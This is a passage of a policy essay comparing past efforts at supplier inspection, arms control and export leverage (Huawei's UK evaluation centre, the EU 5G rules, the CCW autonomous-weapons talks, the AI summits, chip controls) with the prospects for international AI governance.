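Britain made the most thorough attempt to have a supplier prove that its equipment was safe. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, and its staff held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by British officials supervised their work and published annual reports.

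The engineers could read Huawei's source code, which outsiders almost never see. But reading the code proves little unless the software running in the network was built from it, and Huawei built its software so untidily that the centre struggled for years to confirm that it was. In 2019 the board reported that one piece of base-station software had contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. An engineer who fixes a flaw in one copy may leave it in the others. The board found no material progress on the problems it had reported the year before and could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. British officials said they did not think interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects.

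The centre gave Britain knowledge that other governments lacked, and it led to repairs. But it could not determine whether Beijing might one day order Huawei to misuse an update. Britain had a large market and ten years of access to the code, but inspection still did not give it enough confidence to trust Huawei. This weakens the hope that a neutral country could certify a rival's AI, especially since Huawei wanted to be inspected and AI developers may not.

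European governments tried to coordinate, and in October 2019 they published a joint risk assessment that warned about suppliers from "hostile" countries or countries without democratic checks. ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019) pointed out that the assessment did not name China. In January 2020, the *EU 5G toolbox* recommended that each member state assess its suppliers, keep high-risk ones out of the core and other sensitive parts of the network, and ensure that operators did not depend on one company.

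The EU's 5G security toolbox was voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, according to the European Commission. The toolbox gave cautious governments a shared text to cite when Beijing complained, and it influenced laws in several countries. Germany endorsed it but left most of its radio network unchanged.

The GSMA, the operators' trade body, worked with 3GPP to develop tests that apply to every supplier. Auditors examine how a company designs and updates its products, then an approved laboratory checks individual products against published requirements. Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia have all taken part. Germany's cybersecurity agency later based a national certificate on the scheme.

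A common test raises the general level of security and spares suppliers from meeting different demands in each country. That makes it close to a technical standard, and companies from both blocs accepted it easily. But a laboratory tests one version of a product, and the supplier may replace the software a few weeks later. The test also does not cover the laws of the supplier's home country, which were Washington's original objection.

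### Has the EU made its restrictions binding?

As of early December 2026, the EU has not adopted a binding law on high-risk 5G suppliers. The Commission proposed one, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, on 20 January 2026. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) explains that the revision would require operators to phase out components from high-risk suppliers in the key parts of 5G networks. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes this as "mandatory derisking" that builds on the EU's 5G security toolbox. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that operators would have up to 36 months to remove the components from mobile networks after the Commission published its list of suppliers. The Commission could also designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and suppliers tied to those countries could then count as high-risk.

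The European Parliament and the member governments, which negotiate in the Council, must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. The governments supported its general aims but did not want to lose control. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records that several had formal reservations about how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers to check the legal basis. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that they doubted whether the EU has the power to act in this area at all. On 9 June, telecommunications ministers said the mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers was still the most controversial part, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk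 suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Tar's *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026) reports that by July governments wanted more say over which suppliers and countries the EU would list.

In April, China's commerce ministry warned the European Commission that China could investigate European companies and take reciprocal measures over the EU's proposed cybersecurity reform, according to NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology*. In June, China raised the draft at the World Trade Organization and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on risky countries and suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that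 removing equipment could use up the money for new 5G and 6G networks, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state outlet.

At the end of November, EU governments dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, Politico reported. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that they kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Governments also want a more flexible deadline for removing risky suppliers, one that takes account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to a Reuters report summarized in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline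 to remove risky suppliers*.

Under the Commission's original deadline, operators would have until mid-2030 to comply, even if the law took effect in mid-2027 and the Commission published its list the same day. Rühlig expects 6G to arrive in Europe from around 2030, so much of the equipment would be due for replacement anyway. The law would probably affect operators' future purchases more than the equipment they already have.

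### Did the supplier or the rivals behave differently?

Huawei responded to its customers. In 2018, after the British reports had described the defects in its software engineering, it promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. It opened centres in Bonn and Brussels where customers could examine its products, and in 2019 its chairman offered to sign no-spy agreements with governments. Buyers can claim some credit for the engineering programme and the centres. The offer not to spy gave governments little assurance, because they could not check whether Huawei was keeping its word, and Huawei could not promise that Beijing would not interfere.

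China did not change its Intelligence Law, the source of much of the distrust. No buyer seems to have made a change to it a serious condition, and it is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to one for the sake of phone contracts. Chinese pressure did affect third countries' own rules, by helping to remove a provision from the EU's draft law.

Washington did not soften its position in response to Britain's cap or Germany's delay, and its rule on chips changed Huawei's products more than any customer's security conditions did. Allied governments had more influence when they complained that they had no alternative to Huawei. Partly in response, Congress approved $1.5 billion in 2022 to develop networks that combine parts from different makers, so that operators would not have to rely on a few large suppliers. American officials also wanted American companies back in the market.

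## Do these results carry over to AI?

Third countries chair most of the international talks on AI. They have written drafts, hosted summits and gathered large majorities, much as they did in Geneva in the 1960s and in Dubai in 2012. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced the most detailed text, and they use the same consensus rule as the test-ban negotiations.

### Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

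An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss these weapons. They met informally under French and then German chairmen, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts. Diplomats from India, North Macedonia, Latvia, Belgium, Brazil and the Netherlands have since led the group. In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.

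Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its resolution of December 2023 passed by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. Two years later a similar resolution passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 156 to 5, but this time the United States voted against it.

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands became chairman of the expert group in 2024. The members had asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let the United States and Russia take part without accepting that a treaty would follow. In den Bosch combined the governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, according to Reaching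 Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text on the last day. They removed a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack, and another that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch noted that the provisions on tracing how a system reached its decision had also been removed. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

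The report kept an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons and a statement that obeying the law of war requires human control and judgement. The American delegation specifically praised both. But the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, so the statement on human control, like Article VI of the NPT, mostly restated existing US policy.

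### The night of 21 November

The CCW's members then had to decide at their review conference whether to turn the report into a treaty. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland asked for a strict mandate, with three negotiating sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the conference, and about 100 states backed binding rules.

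*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the closed sessions. Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but its account of the sequence is specific enough to show who gave way.

| Time | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
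| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia forced the last two changes by refusing the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. According to JURIST, Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had at least looked for wording everyone could accept, though Washington had suggested taking five years. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate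 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

Bot Mutiny reports that China said it was willing to have a protocol. That position may commit China to little, because in 2018 it narrowly defined the weapons it would ban as systems that nobody can switch off once they are launched, which few armies would want.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. Its members have not decided whether the text will be binding or what it will prohibit, and any member can veto a decision on either question. IANS reports that the American military used a chatbot from Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, and nothing agreed in Geneva would have prevented that.

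### Why the majority did not walk out

The majority could have threatened to write a treaty somewhere else. Canada did this with landmines in October 1996, after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only weak restrictions, and governments signed a complete ban fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban, and several European members have recently withdrawn because of Russian threats.

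The threat to move the talks to another forum was not credible this time, because important third countries had already ruled it out. At the September meeting, South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject elsewhere. India, South Korea and Japan also wanted to stay in the CCW, where the major military powers take part. Russia called any other forum counterproductive. France said it would like to negotiate but would accept any mandate that could win consensus. That helps explain why it joined Ireland's call in October but appears in the Guardian's account among the states that resisted a binding law.

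Several third countries also make the weapons. Turkey and South Korea export armed drones or robotic guns, so their signatures would be valuable, but they were among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. India was in a similar position in 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. It had the most to withhold, and it wanted to keep its options open.

### Summits on military AI

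In 2021 the Dutch parliament asked its government to work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the motion led to a summit in The Hague, which South Korea co-hosted. The summit covered military AI more broadly and produced a non-binding call to use it responsibly. Two more summits followed.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
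|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 states for The Hague, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, while the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* puts the number at more than 60. The larger figure for A Coruña comes from the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The states on that list are mostly European, and India, Brazil and South Africa are not among them.

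The decline had more than one cause. Relations between Washington and its European allies had soured by early 2026. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research also told Reuters that the third text was more concrete than the earlier ones, which made some governments uncomfortable (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). The text asked states to adopt clear chains of command and to share information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because none wanted to accept limits that an adversary might ignore.

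An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a binding agreement that people, not machines, would authorize any use of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that the A Coruña text left this out, and that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed human control over nuclear use to each other in Lima in November 2024, but their governments would not vote for a text on the subject written by others.

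### Summits on AI safety

Britain began a separate series on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, and invited China to the first meeting.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
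| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 states and organizations at first | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit set none. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. India brought both rivals back with a text about access to AI and its benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape the technology, and that some left with mixed feelings.

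The clearest effect on developers came from promises companies made in Seoul, on the eve of the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese firm Zhipu and the Emirati firm G42, agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came near them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published theirs around the Paris summit, the agreed deadline. Britain and South Korea can therefore claim some credit for spreading a practice that American companies had started, although the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can change them.

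Britain also created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. No other third country has come as close to the role that Sweden and Norway played in seismology. But the companies gave access voluntarily, the American government had its own testers, and no Chinese developer is known to have given the institute access to a model before release. The institute provides expertise to one rival's companies but does not help the two rivals check on each other.

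### The UN panel and the rivals' own talks

In September 2024 UN members agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and hold regular meetings of governments to discuss AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote in August 2025. The resolution does not cover military uses of AI. The panel's forty experts assess research but do not recommend rules.

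The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China and most American allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The governments' meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Its chairs can summarize the discussion, but the meeting cannot adopt binding rules. Like the Internet Governance Forum, it gives governments without AI companies of their own a place to be heard. There is no evidence so far that any developer has changed a model because of the panel or the Dialogue.

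The United States and China have held their most sensitive discussions on AI without third countries, much as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the partial test ban of 1963 without the eight non-aligned delegations. American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. In May 2026 the two governments announced that they would resume them. That November, during the week of the conference on autonomous weapons, Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control of such weapons, according to American officials. No third country appears to have brought about the new talks, and neither government has announced a limit on its AI developers as a result of them.

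### Chips as a lever

Four third countries have something that both rivals would find very hard to replace.

| Country | What its companies control | What its government has used this for |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and it leads in the older generation | It has blocked sales of the newest machines to China since 2019, and restricted some older ones from 2023 |
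| Japan | Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for ASML's newest process, and Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals | It has restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | It sought waivers for Korean factories in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips | It has required licences for sales to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

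None of the four is known to have asked either rival for an AI safety rule in return for supplies. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions followed a long American campaign to slow China's chip industry, so Washington was in effect using its allies' control over supplies against Beijing. Taiwan tried to use its own leverage in September 2025, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan suspended the limits within days.

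Conjecture and ControlAI want countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to act together against any power that races for superintelligence, while Leicht thinks using that leverage would be economic suicide. These countries' dependence on the United States supports Leicht's view. Taiwan needs American arms, and South Korea and Japan host American troops. ASML builds the light source for its newest machines at a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could also halt production of those machines.

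An embargo also works slowly, because chips and machines that a country already owns keep running. Suppose a rival's data centres have 100 units of computing power and add 5 a month. After six months without new supplies, the rival would have 100 units instead of 130, a shortfall of 23 per cent. After a year the shortfall would be 37.5 per cent. But retaliation can hurt within weeks. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

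A sole supplier doesn't have to worry about members leaving, as a coalition of ten does, but it faces all of the retaliation alone. A government might accept the retaliation to prevent a catastrophe it believed was close, but none has yet said it believes one is.

### Whose signature would matter?

The superpowers made concessions over the NPT because West Germany, Japan, India and others could have built a bomb. Few countries could strike a similar bargain over the most advanced AI, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all the leading models. A promise by Brazil or Italy not to train one would not remove a competitor. In the restraint table, other countries' latent capability lowered each superpower's payoff by 1 point in the 1960s. Most countries' latent capability in advanced AI is close to zero today.

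The comparison seems to hold better for older abilities. Suppose a model that can help someone design a dangerous virus costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. Matching it would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five, which most governments and many companies could afford. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, others can use the model without paying to train it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba regularly publish weights, and some American companies have done so too.

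A rule meant to keep such abilities from terrorists or criminals would therefore need nearly every state to join, as the NPT did. In 1968 a government promised not to build a weapon itself, but for AI it would have to promise to police people and servers on its territory. A government that can't do that has little to offer. Those that can would probably ask for access to advanced models and chips in return, as Mexico asked for nuclear equipment in 1967. In New Delhi, governments already wanted wider access to AI.

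By 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no other country should have nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such agreement about AI, so the first obstacle to an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the lack of a joint draft for third countries to amend. Chinese companies also win users abroad by giving models away, and third countries that rely on those models have reason to oppose a ban on releasing them.

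### Private companies and weak verification

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes that the NPT covered. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a government that signed a safety norm would still have to impose it on them at home, so a rival's signature gives less assurance than it did in 1968. Private development also gives third countries an option they did not have then. They can deal with a developer directly, as Britain and South Korea did in 2024, or set conditions for selling in their markets. Leicht objects that American companies can ask Washington to push back.

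Verification is also harder for AI. Training a large model produces nothing comparable to the seismic waves of a nuclear test, although the data centres are visible from space and inspectors could count the chips in them. Autonomous weapons are even harder to verify, because a software update may allow a drone that was under a pilot's control to choose its own targets. An inspector who examined the drone before the update would learn little. British engineers with access to Huawei's source code had a similar difficulty.

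Late detection may also do more damage with AI. The earlier calculation assumed that a cheater gets 3 points a year for *n* hidden years and then 1 point a year. Suppose the hidden work also gives the cheater a permanent lead worth *b* extra points a year after discovery. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating only when *dⁿ* ≥ 1/(2 − *b*). Without a lasting lead, *b* is 0 and the condition is *dⁿ* ≥ ½, as before. If *b* is 0.5 and discovery takes four years, *d* must be at least 0.90 instead of 0.84. If *b* is 1, *d* would have to be 1, so no government that values the future even slightly less than the present would keep the rule.

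Researchers disagree mainly about how large *b* would be. Conjecture and ControlAI expect a leader's advantage to grow without limit, in which case monitoring has to stop the work before it succeeds. If competitors can catch up within months, as they often have so far, *b* is small and a trusted inspector could be as useful as the seismologists were. Quick detection would then bring the punishment forward and give the cheater less time to build a lead. Tran's certifiers could detect cheating quickly only if both rivals admitted them to data centres that each now treats as a matter of national security.
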